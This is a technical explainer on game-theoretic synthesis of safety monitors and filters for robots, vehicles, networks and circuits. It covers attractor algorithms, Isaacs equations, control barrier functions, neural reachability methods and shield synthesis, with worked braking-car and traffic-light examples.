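If the two sides move at the same moment, states no longer divide cleanly into won and lost. A robot in the corridor that tosses a coin passes each person with probability one half, and ten in a row with probability $1/1024$. The robot has no strategy that guarantees safety, and the opponent has none that guarantees a collision by any particular round.

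Many monitors move after the main controller and before the disturbance. A safety filter, for example, receives the main controller's command before it acts, but it must act before the next gust of wind. A state is then safe if, for every command, there is an intervention that works against every disturbance. Receiving the command first can make the monitor less strict. The factory robot's monitor observes only the speed and the arm, so it keeps a folded arm locked whenever the speed is 1. If it also observed the commands, and only a command could make the robot accelerate, it would have to lock the arm only when the main controller commanded acceleration and extension in the same step. On a slope, the robot might speed up without a command, so the monitor would again have to keep the arm locked the whole time at speed 1.

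### Why LAAS-CNRS dropped the game solver

The researchers who developed SMOF tried to produce its rules by solving a game. Their 2015 paper, *Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules*, compares two programs that compute what the monitor should do from a formal model of a robot and its hazards.

The game-based program used UPPAAL-TIGA, a tool for games in which time matters. Cassez and colleagues introduce the tool with the example of a juggler who must keep two plates spinning on sticks. He can spin only one at a time, for at least one second. A spin of up to two seconds keeps a plate stable for three seconds, and a longer one keeps it stable for five. A mosquito sometimes touches a plate, which shortens the plate's remaining stable time by one second, and then stays away from both plates for at least $D$ seconds. For a given $D$, UPPAAL-TIGA determines whether the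 juggler can keep both plates up forever and, if so, produces a strategy for him.

The other program searches through strategies by *branch and bound*. It assigns interventions to the warning states one at a time and calls the model checker NuSMV to test the partial strategy. If the partial strategy has already failed, the program drops it along with every way of completing it.

In the mobile robot example, the monitor can brake or do nothing at speed 1 with the arm extended. In each of the two warning states with the arm folded, it can do nothing, brake, lock the arm, or brake and lock the arm together. The search therefore covers $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ combinations. Nine are safe from every non-catastrophic state, but six of them brake at speed 1 with the arm folded, so the robot could never reach speed 2. The remaining three match the number that Machin and colleagues' program returned.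 With twenty warning states and four options in each, there would be about a trillion combinations, and the search would depend on discarding most of them early.

LAAS-CNRS did not adopt the game solver, for performance reasons, even though the attractor algorithm needs only linear time. Masson gives the same explanation in her thesis. The difficulty is probably that SMOF requires the robot not only to stay safe but also to be able to reach the states it needs for its work. Whether the robot could have reached speed 2 depends on all the plays that a strategy leaves open, whereas a single play is enough to show that the monitor has failed to keep the robot safe. The attractor algorithm does not test for this kind of reachability, and the group had to reformulate the problem before UPPAAL-TIGA could handle it. NuSMV can check such requirements directly.

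The comparison is therefore evidence about one general-purpose tool on a harder problem, and gives little evidence about how fast plain safety games can be solved. Other researchers have continued to build monitors with games. Masson describes one by Bloem and colleagues, also from 2015, in which winning includes changing the system's output as little as possible. The monitor may correct the output for a fixed number of steps. If another fault occurs within that time, it stops minimizing its changes and enforces only safety.

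### Taking moves away from the opponent

When the SMOF designers assumed that workers never put boxes on the robot, they removed some of the opponent's moves. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that removing the opponent's moves never shrinks the winning region.

The proof compares two runs of the attractor algorithm, one with all the opponent's moves and one with some of them deleted. Both start from the same catastrophic states. Suppose that after some pass the restricted game's losing set lies inside the full game's. If the next pass adds a state to the restricted game's losing set, then the opponent can answer every intervention in that state with a remaining move into the set. The same moves exist in the full game and lead into its losing set, so the state is lost there too. The restricted losing set therefore stays inside the full one on every pass. The argument fails if the designer deletes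 the monitor's moves, as the robot without brakes illustrates.

A limit on the opponent has to be modeled by deleting the moves that would break it. If breaking the limit were treated as another bad state, the opponent could win by doing so. If it can always do so eventually, the algorithm puts every state into the losing set.

Hsain and Almuhammadi tested their method on a small computer network under attack. The network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server, joined by six one-way links. One link is a forgotten VPN connection that lets an attacker go from the gateway to the workstation. The attacker starts in control of the gateway. On each turn it can spread to a clean machine along a link, destroy a machine it controls, or wait. The defender, which takes the monitor's place, can check a machine for intruders, disconnect it, reconnect it or repair it.

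The defender must keep the database and the backup server from both being compromised or destroyed at the same time, and must keep at least three machines in operation. In the reference version, the attacker may use its destroy action at most twice.

Each machine has five possible conditions, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. A position also records whose turn it is, the status of the safety requirements (six values) and how much of the attacker's allowance is gone (four values), so there are 150,000 positions. Because the position records the allowance, a strategy without memory can stay within it. Of these positions, 100,000 already count as violations. The algorithm added 19,238 more on its first pass, then 6,392, 256 and 384 on the next three, and left a winning region of 23,730. The starting position is in that region, so the network is defensible.

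They then solved four variations. To measure how well the defence works in practice, they trained two reinforcement learning programs against each other, one for each side, and confined both to the winning region so that neither requirement could fail. The last column gives the average share of clean machines over the final 200 of 3,000 training episodes, across ten runs.

| Version | Winning positions | Defender's actions permitted | Clean machines |
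|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Thirteen links instead of six | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destroy actions | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must operate | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| No VPN bypass | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

The results agree with the theorem. Lifting the limit on destroy actions gives the attacker more moves, and the winning region shrinks by 13.5 percent. Removing the bypass takes a move away from the attacker, and the region grows by 128 positions. Allowing the network to run with two machines gives the largest region, but it changes what counts as a catastrophe, so the defender guarantees less.

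The size of the winning region is a poor predictor of what share of the machines the defender keeps clean. The version with thirteen links and the one without the bypass differ by only 548 winning positions, yet the defender keeps 23 percent of the machines clean in one and 81 percent in the other. The attacker can eventually reach every machine in both versions. The links mainly change how fast it does so, which affects how many machines it holds at a time but hardly affects whether the defender can prevent a violation.

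The theorem also does not extend to opponents that are still learning, because it compares what perfect opponents can force. The attacker with unlimited destroy actions has strictly more options than the reference attacker, but it did worse until about episode 1,770, more than halfway through training. Destroying a machine does not reduce the number of clean ones, because the attacker can only destroy machines it already controls. While the unlimited attacker was still trying actions at random, a third of its options were attempts to spread, compared with half for the reference attacker once it had used up its two destroy actions.

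Solving each of these games took almost no time on a laptop, but each added machine multiplies the number of positions by five. With the same requirements, a network of ten machines would have about 469 million positions, and even an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of positions would no longer be quick.

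## Solving the game for continuous motion

The attractor algorithm works through a finite list of states, but a moving vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, and the monitor and the opponent both act at every instant. A designer could divide each quantity into a few levels, as SMOF's users do, and add margins to account for changes within a level. The theory of differential games handles continuous motion directly. It replaces the list of winning states with a function that gives every state a number whose sign determines who wins.

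### From winning to winning by a distance

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory at the RAND Corporation, where he worked as a mathematician from 1948 to 1954. His colleagues there, who did research for the US Air Force, wanted a rule for steering a missile at an enemy aircraft, but each rule they discussed failed if the aircraft made the right manoeuvre. In a recollection quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he explained that nobody could find the missile's best pursuit without also working out how the aircraft could best escape. One of the games in his 1951 report has a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty parking lot, where the pedestrian can only hope to avoid the car until rescue arrives. A safety monitor has the pedestrian's role in this game, and the disturbance has the driver's.

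Isaacs (1954) formally defined *differential games* in *Differential Games II*. In a differential game, the state changes according to a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state. One player chooses $u$ at every moment and the other chooses $d$.

Isaacs distinguished a *game of kind*, which ends in a win or a loss, such as capture or escape, from a *game of degree*, in which the players compete over a number. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, reports that for nearly all pursuit games of interest, mathematicians have proved that every starting state is either capturable or safe. A surface that Isaacs named the *barrier* separates the capturable states from the safe ones. On the barrier, each player can stop the other from pushing the state to the side where the other wins, so the state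 moves along the surface if both play perfectly.

Isaacs also showed how to turn a game of kind, where the question is whether the pursuer catches the evader, into a game of degree. The pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance between them over the whole chase, and the evader tries to maximise it. The pursuer has caught the evader if that distance falls below the capture radius. An optimal strategy for the distance game also wins the original game wherever a win is possible, because if any evader strategy can keep the distance above the radius, the one that guarantees the largest distance can too.

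The distance is more useful to a monitor than the verdict. It measures how much margin remains before the game is lost, and comparing it across neighbouring states shows which way to steer.

### The value function and its equation

To apply this to a monitor, the designer needs a *margin function* $g(x)$ that is negative in catastrophic states and positive elsewhere. A common choice is the distance to the nearest catastrophic state. The *value function* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from state $x$ onwards if the monitor plays to maximize it and the opponent to minimize it.

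Hsu and colleagues give the equation for a system that moves in discrete steps up to some final step $H$:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x).$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $V_{k+1}(f(x,u,d))$ is the value of the next state, after the command $u$ and the disturbance $d$ have acted.
- $\min_{d \in D}$ lets the opponent pick the most harmful disturbance within the disturbance bound $D$.
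- $\max_{u \in U}$ lets the monitor pick the command whose worst outcome is best. The maximum stands outside the minimum because the monitor commits first.
- The outer minimum compares this future margin with the present one, $g(x)$. Without it, a system could pass through a catastrophic state and still get a good value for reaching safety afterwards.
- $V_H(x) = g(x)$ starts the calculation. At the last step no future remains, so the value is the present margin.

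A computer calculates the values backwards from step $H$. If the margin function took only the values $+1$ and $-1$, each backward step would be one pass of the attractor algorithm. As the horizon grows, the values usually stop changing after finitely many steps, which gives $V(x)$ for a game that goes on forever. The winning region is the set of states where $V(x) \ge 0$, and the best fallback policy is to choose, in each state, the command that attains the maximum.

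The winning region has a property called *robust controlled invariance*. A set $\Omega$ has this property if there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$f(x, \pi(x), d) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } d \in D.$$

The policy keeps the system inside the set for one more step whatever the disturbance does, and repeating this at every step keeps it there forever. A monitor can therefore guarantee safety for all time without checking an infinite future. Hsu and colleagues call the set a *safe set* if it also contains no catastrophic state, and the winning region is the largest safe set.

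A monitor can use a smaller safe set. Some are very easy to find, but it is hard to find one large enough to be useful. In a building where nothing else moves, a robot that stays still will never collide with anything, but it will do no work. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic.

The order of moves, which decided the corridor game, often doesn't matter in continuous time. Suppose the command and the disturbance enter the equations of motion as separate terms in a sum, like the forces from the brakes and the wind. The monitor's best command is then the same whatever the disturbance is at that instant, so the monitor gains nothing by moving second. *Isaacs's condition* is the general requirement that the order of moves not matter. Bernhard notes that pursuit games in which each player steers its own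 vehicle satisfy it automatically.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap $s$ to the obstacle and its speed $v$, and its margin function is $s$. The monitor's strongest command is to brake at 8 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate $b$ stops after $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so under this command it needs $400/16 = 25$ m to stop from 20 m/s.

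Now let the opponent control the road surface and remove up to 2 m/s² of grip. The monitor can count on only 6 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes $400/12 = 33.3$ m. The value function is the gap that remains after the worst-case stop:

$$V(s, v) = s - \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the value is 6.7 m at 40 m from the obstacle and $-3.3$ m at 30 m. At 30 m the opponent has already won, because the car could hit the obstacle 2.3 seconds later at 6.3 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

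Under worst-case braking, the value stays constant because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. If the road has more grip than the worst case, the value rises. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating at 3 m/s², the value falls quickly because the gap is shrinking by 20 m per second while the stopping distance is growing by 10 m per second.

This matters when the brakes respond late. Suppose 0.5 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold, and the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout. The car travels $20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.5^2 = 10.4$ m and reaches 21.5 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another $21.5^2/12 = 38.5$ m, so the car needs about 48.9 m in total. In general, with a delay $\tau$, an acceleration $a$ and a guaranteed braking rate $b$, the distance is

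$$D(v) = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

The boundary of the winning region follows from these formulas. The table lists the smallest gap from which the monitor can still win.

| Speed | Full grip | Opponent removes 2 m/s² | Same, with delay and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.3 m | 16.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 33.3 m | 48.9 m |
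| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 75.0 m | 98.1 m |

Plotted with the gap on the horizontal axis and the speed on the vertical axis, each column gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The winning region lies below and to the right of the curve. With reduced grip and no delay, doubling the gap from 33.3 to 66.7 m raises the highest safe speed only from 20 to 28 m/s. Each power given to the opponent moves the curve to the right.

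If the brakes respond to the monitor's request after a delay, a full model would include the time since the request as a third state variable. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, the car can stop in time if the brakes are already on, but may not if the monitor has only just requested braking.

### When to let a command through

Once the designer has the value function, the monitor needs only a one-step check. It computes the worst state that the main controller's command $u$ could lead to, and lets the command through if the value there is not negative:

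$$\phi(x, u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_{d \in D} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best fallback policy.

This rule follows from the Isaacs equation. If the current value is non-negative, the equation implies that at least one command keeps the next value non-negative against every disturbance, and the fallback policy picks such a command. The system therefore stays in the winning region whether the monitor passes the main controller's command or replaces it. The value is never larger than the present margin, so the margin also stays non-negative and the system never enters a catastrophic state. One step of lookahead is enough because the value function already accounts for all later steps.

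Suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the brakes respond at once. The car is 36 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. If the main controller commands a constant speed, the gap at the next check will be 34 m and the value will be 0.7 m, so the monitor lets the command through. If the main controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the value at the next check will be $-0.4$ m, so the monitor brakes.

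However, this monitor can make the ride rough by switching between full braking and acceleration every tenth of a second. If the road has full grip, 0.1 seconds of braking raises the value to 3.3 m. If the main controller is still commanding acceleration, the car can then accelerate for one step before the monitor has to brake again. Hsu and colleagues describe this chatter near the boundary as a reason to look for monitors that intervene more gradually.

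### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* provides a gradual intervention and spares the designer from solving the game. The designer chooses a smooth function $h(x)$ that is non-negative on a proposed safe set. By a theorem of the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, the system stays in the set if $h$ is never decreasing on the boundary. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, explain how the barrier condition extends this to the interior. At every state, some command must satisfy

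$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces $\alpha h$ with any suitable increasing function of $h$.) Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

To make the condition robust, the designer includes the disturbance. Suppose the system moves according to $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u + W(x)d$, with a disturbance no larger than $\delta$. The most harmful disturbance lowers $\dot h$ by $|\nabla h \cdot W|\,\delta$, where the gradient $\nabla h$ records how $h$ changes with each state variable. The monitor must therefore ensure that

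$$\nabla h \cdot F + (\nabla h \cdot G)\,u - |\nabla h \cdot W|\,\delta \ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

At each moment, the monitor solves a small optimisation problem to find, among all commands that satisfy this inequality, the one closest to the main controller's. The inequality is linear in the command, so a computer can solve the problem quickly while the system runs. With a single inequality, the solution can be written as a formula. The monitor leaves the main controller's command unchanged if it already satisfies the inequality, and otherwise shifts it just far enough to do so.

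For the car, the value function $s - v^2/12$ can serve as $h$. To keep the algebra simple, let the opponent's 2 m/s² push the car forward at all times, which is slightly pessimistic when it is not braking. The inequality then limits the commanded acceleration to

$$u \le \frac{6\alpha h}{v} - 8.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the acceleration limit at 70 m from the obstacle is 3 m/s², which is the car's maximum. At 60 m the car may no longer accelerate. It must brake at 3 m/s² at 50 m, 6 m/s² at 40 m, and the full 8 m/s² at 33.3 m. The switching monitor would have done nothing until the gap fell to about 36 m, then braked as hard as it could.

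To brake smoothly, the barrier monitor has to intervene earlier. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 delays its first intervention at this speed to 40.7 m, but makes the braking build up much more abruptly. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which permitting faster decay makes a filter less restrictive but more short-sighted.

The car is an unusually easy case because its value function has a formula. For most systems nobody knows the value function, so the designer has to propose some other $h$, and an obvious choice may not work. For example, the gap $s$ is not a valid barrier function for this car. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on the acceleration, so no command can satisfy the inequality when the car is too fast.

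Choi and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to constrain the rate of change as well. For the car, this could give the rule $v \le 0.3\,s$, with speed in metres per second and the gap in metres. A car at the rule's limit has to brake at $0.3v$ to stay within it. At a top speed of 20 m/s that is 6 m/s², which is all the braking the monitor can rely on, so a factor larger than 0.3 would not be safe at that speed. The rule can be used without solving the game, but it allows 20 m/s only beyond 66.7 m, twice the distance the car needs. At 10 m/s it requires four times the necessary distance.

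With a barrier function, the designer avoids computing the whole winning region, but the certified safe set may be much smaller than the largest one, and the monitor will refuse harmless commands that would take the system outside the certified set. The designer must also find a valid barrier function, and Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods for doing so work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. Textbook definitions, including the one in Bahati and colleagues, also allow commands of any size, whereas real brakes have a limit.

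Bahati and colleagues construct $h$ for obstacles with complicated shapes from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation. Their four-legged and humanoid robots did this in real time as obstacles moved. The method accounts for the geometry, but the designer must still combine $h$ with a model of how the robot moves.

A monitor that uses a valid barrier function $h$ guarantees only that $h$ stays non-negative. Choi and colleagues give examples in which the monitor does this but causes state variables that $h$ does not constrain to grow without limit. They recommend checking the stability of these variables before relying on the monitor.

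If the disturbance has no known bound, the designer can ask for a weaker property. *An offender–defender safety game* (Krstic, 2024) uses *input-to-state safety*, which allows a disturbance to push the system out of the safe set. The disturbance's size limits how far the system can leave the set, so a small disturbance causes at most a small violation.

Krstic also constructs a game from the barrier function without solving the Isaacs equation. He starts with a given $h$ and simple strategies for both sides, then works out a payoff for which closely related strategies are optimal. In one example, two players control the same vehicle, one choosing its speed and the other its steering, while a wind blows towards an obstacle. The player who controls the speed wins in either role, preventing a collision as defender and causing one as attacker. This result holds for the payoff Krstic constructs,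 which also penalizes each player for using its controls, so it does not prove that steering is useless for avoiding obstacles in general.

### Why grids stop at about six variables

The standard way to solve the Isaacs equation numerically is to cover the state space with a grid, store a value at every grid point and work backwards in time. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of points. With 81 points per variable, three variables need about 531,000 points, which a laptop can easily handle. Six variables need 280 billion points, or more than a terabyte of memory at four bytes each. A quadrotor drone has 13 variables for its position, orientation, velocity and rotation, and would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ points.

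Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous state variables, while Bernhard put it at three or four. He may have been using a stricter standard, because he points out that the players' best strategies depend on the gradient of the value function, which is harder to compute accurately than the value itself.

Designers can sometimes reduce the number of variables. Two aircraft at the same altitude have six variables between them, a position in two dimensions and a heading for each. A collision depends only on their relative position and heading, so three variables are enough. Such shortcuts depend on the structure of the system, and many robots don't allow them.

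### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach, introduced by Bansal and Tomlin in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes in a state and a time and outputs a value. It uses the Isaacs equation for continuous time, which is what the discrete equation becomes as the steps shrink:

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ g(x) - V \Big\} = 0.$$

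The first term is the rate at which the value changes when both sides play their best. The equation requires that neither term is negative and at least one is zero, so either the value stays constant under best play or the current margin is the smallest one to come. Training samples random states and times, measures how far the left-hand side is from zero (the *residual*), and adjusts the network to reduce it.

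A value function can have kinks, where it has no gradient and so cannot satisfy the equation in the ordinary sense. Isaacs's colleagues at RAND objected that his theory had "No existence theorem". According to Bernhard, *viscosity solutions*, which Crandall and Lions introduced in the 1980s, resolved this for a large class of games. Kinks remain a practical problem for a network that learns from gradients.

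*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated games to the training. From a random state, the program tries many command sequences for one player while the other follows the strategy implied by the current network. The best result becomes a target for the network to match. The program then repeats this with the roles reversed. Training took 4.2 hours for a 13-variable quadrotor and 5.4 hours for a 20-variable game between two drones.

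In simulation, a quadrotor had to avoid a pillar at high speed in worst-case wind. With MADR, it stayed safe in 98.9 percent of 100,000 runs, compared with 86.6 percent for ISAACS, a method that trains a controller and an adversary against each other. In a six-variable chase between two wheeled robots, which is small enough to solve on a grid, MADR's unsafe region covered 7.82 percent of the test area, compared with the true 7.51 percent. The overlap between the two regions was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

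Play near the boundary was less accurate than this overlap suggests. Teoh and colleagues started 100 chases from states that were only just safe according to the grid solution. A pursuer using the grid solution caught an evader using MADR in 17 of the 100 chases and an evader using plain DeepReach in 71. It caught even an evader using the grid solution in 10, so some of the error comes from the numerical methods rather than the networks.

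Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, note that such networks are risky as monitors partly because training penalises overestimates and underestimates of the value equally. An underestimate makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily, but an overestimate can make it treat a lost state as safe. Their method, ConDR, therefore trains the network to stay slightly below the true value.

The comparison of the methods used the two-aircraft game, starting from states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. One aircraft flew straight unless its monitor intervened. The other chased it, either by always turning towards it or by following a learned attack strategy.

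| Monitor | Overlap with true unsafe region | Unsafe states classed as safe | Collisions, simple chase | Collisions, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| MADR | 0.952 | 2.66% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

MADR has the best overlap of the three and by far the most collisions. A monitor that intervenes as late as possible lets the system come up to the boundary, so a thin strip of misclassified states there can cause many collisions while barely changing the overlap. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MADR, since Givens and colleagues trained it for 15,000 rounds on this game, whereas Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 on their chase.

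ConDR did worse on larger problems. When the same game used all six variables, it still allowed collisions in 7.8 percent of runs against the learned attack, all of them from safe starting states. On the 13-variable quadrotor, it reduced collisions from 8.5 to 5.2 percent, while MADR reduced them only to 7.9 percent. Nobody could confirm that the quadrotor's starting states were safe, so some of its collisions may have been unavoidable.

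Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoid gradients. When commands enter the equations linearly, the best command is usually at one of its limits, such as full braking, so their program tries each limit and compares the values of the resulting states. They tested it on systems with up to 80 variables, and on a simulated racing car whose monitor received an overhead image of more than 16,000 pixels. The car had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds on new tracks, while the same main controller crashed in 48 percent of runs without a monitor. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6 percent. A physical model car crashed three times in its first lap without the monitor, then completed ten laps with it and had no collisions.

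None of these networks has the guarantee that an exact solution provides. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. But their trained network only approximates that solution, and it violated the required inequality at 1 to 3 percent of randomly sampled points, compared with 25 to 52 percent for DeepReach and MADR.

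Sampling can support a statistical guarantee instead. For a quadrotor flying through a gate, Feng and colleagues certified a region covering 3.65 percent of the state space, in which at most 1 percent of starting states lead to a violation. From most of the remaining states, a violation was unavoidable, and neither of the two rival methods produced a region that passed the test. But a 1 percent failure rate is ten million times the $10^{-9}$ that aviation rules allow for catastrophic failures, although that limit is per flight hour, not per starting state. The guarantee is also an average over random states, so it offers little protection against an opponent who can steer the system towards the states that fail.

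A proof would have to bound the residual over the whole region instead of at sampled points. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) pursues this for games with random disturbances, using inequalities that allow verification on a bounded region.

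## How much the monitor restricts the system

Besides winning the safety game, a monitor must be *permissive*, meaning that it leaves the system free to do its task. A monitor that kept a robot's brakes on permanently would win the game because the robot would never hit anyone, but the robot could not do any work. Researchers measure permissiveness by the states the system can still reach, by how often or how much the monitor changes the main controller's commands, and by asking the people at the controls. These measures sometimes rank the same monitors differently.

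### Which states the robot can still reach

SMOF assumes that a robot can do its tasks if it can move freely among a wide range of states. Masson describes two versions of this requirement. *Simple permissiveness* requires that the robot can reach every non-catastrophic state from its initial state. *Universal permissiveness* requires that it can reach every non-catastrophic state from every other one. For each such state $s$, the designer gives the model checker one of two formulas:

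$$\text{simple: } EF(s) \qquad\qquad \text{universal: } AG(EF(s))$$

$EF$ means "some path leads to", and $AG$ means "in every state the system can reach". The monitor may cut some paths between two states, but not all.

The simple and universal tests differ when an intervention is irreversible. If an emergency stop permanently disables the motors, a robot can pass the simple test because it could have reached every state before the stop, but it fails the universal test because it can't reach any moving state afterwards.

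The SMOF software has a third test, for "continuous reachability". The instructions from LAAS-CNRS class the other two as "reduced permissiveness", so this one is presumably stricter. It may require that the robot can move between states without an intervention.

The mobile robot with brakes but no arm lock is safe but fails these tests, because its monitor has to brake at speed 1 even when the arm is folded. There are 20 ways to pick a starting state and a different end state from the five non-catastrophic states, and the robot can get from start to end in 16 of them. The other four all end at speed 2 with the arm folded, so a robot that starts at rest fails even the simple test.

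If the monitor can lock the arm at speed 1 instead of braking, all 20 journeys are possible.

Reachability is a coarse measure, however. If the monitor locked the arm at speed 1 but braked whenever the robot reached speed 2, the robot would repeatedly speed up and drop back to speed 1 after a single step. All 20 journeys would remain possible, so this strategy passes the universal test even though the robot can never hold its top speed.

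The universal test can also be too strict. Masson reports that when SMOF finds no acceptable strategy, the permissiveness requirement is often the reason. Her thesis adds a tool that identifies the restrictions that cause the failure, another that suggests new interventions, and a third that replaces the general requirement with one based on the robot's tasks. With the third tool, the designer lists the functions the robot must keep, and the monitor has to leave open only the states those functions need. If the mobile robot's work never required top speed, the designer could accept brakes alone and save the cost of the lock. In Masson's version of the arm example, SMOF found one strategy under the general requirement and a second when it used the task-based requirement.

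*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* uses three metrics to measure the same trade-off for monitors that detect errors in machine-learning components. "Safety gain" measures the monitor's benefit, "residual hazard" measures the danger that remains, and "availability cost" measures the loss of performance. A monitor that always kept a robot's brakes on would leave almost no residual hazard but have a very high availability cost.

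### The perfect filter

A finer measure is which individual commands the monitor changes. An ideal monitor would change a command only when passing it on could lead to an unavoidable catastrophe. Hsu and colleagues show that such a monitor exists in principle. They assume that the system starts in the winning region $\Omega^*$ and follows its equation $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$, that every disturbance stays within the bound $D$, and that the system must stay safe against all such disturbances. They also assume that the monitor knows the state exactly and can replace the whole command.

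For each state $x$, the safe commands are those that keep the next state in the winning region:

$$U^s(x) = \{\, u \in U : f(x,u,d) \in \Omega^* \ \text{for every } d \in D \,\}.$$

Their proposition states that a filter can pass every command in $U^s(x)$ unchanged, replace any other command with one from $U^s(x)$, and keep the system safe forever. The one-step check on the value function is such a filter.

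The proposition also covers task performance. Suppose a designer wants the fastest controller among all those that are safe. According to the proposition, the designer can instead install the perfect filter and look for the fastest controller behind it, ignoring safety altogether. The result is equally fast, for two reasons:

- A controller that guarantees safety never leaves the winning region, because no controller can guarantee safety outside it. All its commands are therefore in $U^s(x)$, and the filter passes every one. The fastest safe controller loses nothing.
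- Any controller combined with the filter is itself a safe controller. No combination can therefore be faster than the fastest safe controller.

This lets one team build the monitor without knowing the task while another builds or trains the main controller without considering safety. If the task changes, the monitor can stay the same.

This result applies to the best controller that could be used with the filter, but an existing controller may do much worse. If it keeps issuing commands that would take the system out of the winning region, the filter will keep overriding it. Hsu and colleagues describe main controllers that account for the filter when planning. In one experiment, including the value function in a learning controller's reward made interventions less frequent and helped the controller learn.

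A perfect filter is rarely available because it requires the exact winning region, which grid methods can compute only for systems with up to about six continuous variables. A monitor that uses a smaller safe set is still safe, but the separation no longer holds, because the fastest safe controller may need to pass through states outside that set. For example, the rule $v \le 0.3\,s$ makes a car travelling at 20 m/s start slowing down at twice the necessary distance, and improving the main controller cannot recover the lost time.

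The ideal is easier to reach for finite systems. In *supervisory control*, an algorithm generates a supervisor from a model of the system and a list of requirements. Eclipse's *Module 3.2* lists four guarantees for the supervisor: safety, controllability, non-blockingness and maximal permissiveness. Controllability means the supervisor never relies on blocking an event it cannot control, and non-blockingness means the system can always complete its task. Maximal permissiveness means the supervisor blocks only what it must to provide the other three guarantees.

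### Shields that change as little as possible

Digital circuits need a different measure, because a monitor that corrects one output may have to correct the next few. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) counts the consecutive steps on which the monitor's output differs from the main controller's. The monitor, called a shield, enforces a few critical properties on a circuit that is too complex to verify, and it must correct each output immediately.

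In their main example, the circuit controls the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. It may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but the shield enforces only three properties:

1. The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
2. Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

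A shield could satisfy all three properties by keeping both lights red forever. Bloem and colleagues prevent this by making unnecessary interference a loss too. In each round of their game, the opponent chooses the inputs and the circuit's output, and the shield then chooses the final output. The shield loses if the final output violates a property or if the shield changes the circuit's output without permission. It gets permission when the circuit's output would leave the winning region, and keeps it for $k$ steps, including the current one. Unnecessary interference is therefore another kind of bad state, so the usual algorithm for safety games can solve the whole problem. The program tries $k = 1$ first and raises $k$ until it finds a winning strategy.

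The result is a *k-stabilising* shield, which is designed for rare errors. If a second error occurs before recovery from the first is over, the shield stops limiting its changes.

To test the traffic-light shield, Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a controller. The first appeared when the last car left the farm road at a particular moment. The controller then switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield turned both lights red instead. A correct controller could have kept the farm road green or turned both lights red, so the shield tracked both possibilities. On the next step the controller again gave the highway a green light, which is correct only after both lights have been red. The shield therefore dropped the other possibility and passed the output through.

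The shield had changed one output. If it had kept the farm road green, the controller's next output would have been another forbidden switch, and the shield would have had to intervene again. Requiring $k = 1$ rules out that choice. The second bug left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield corrected it by turning both lights red.

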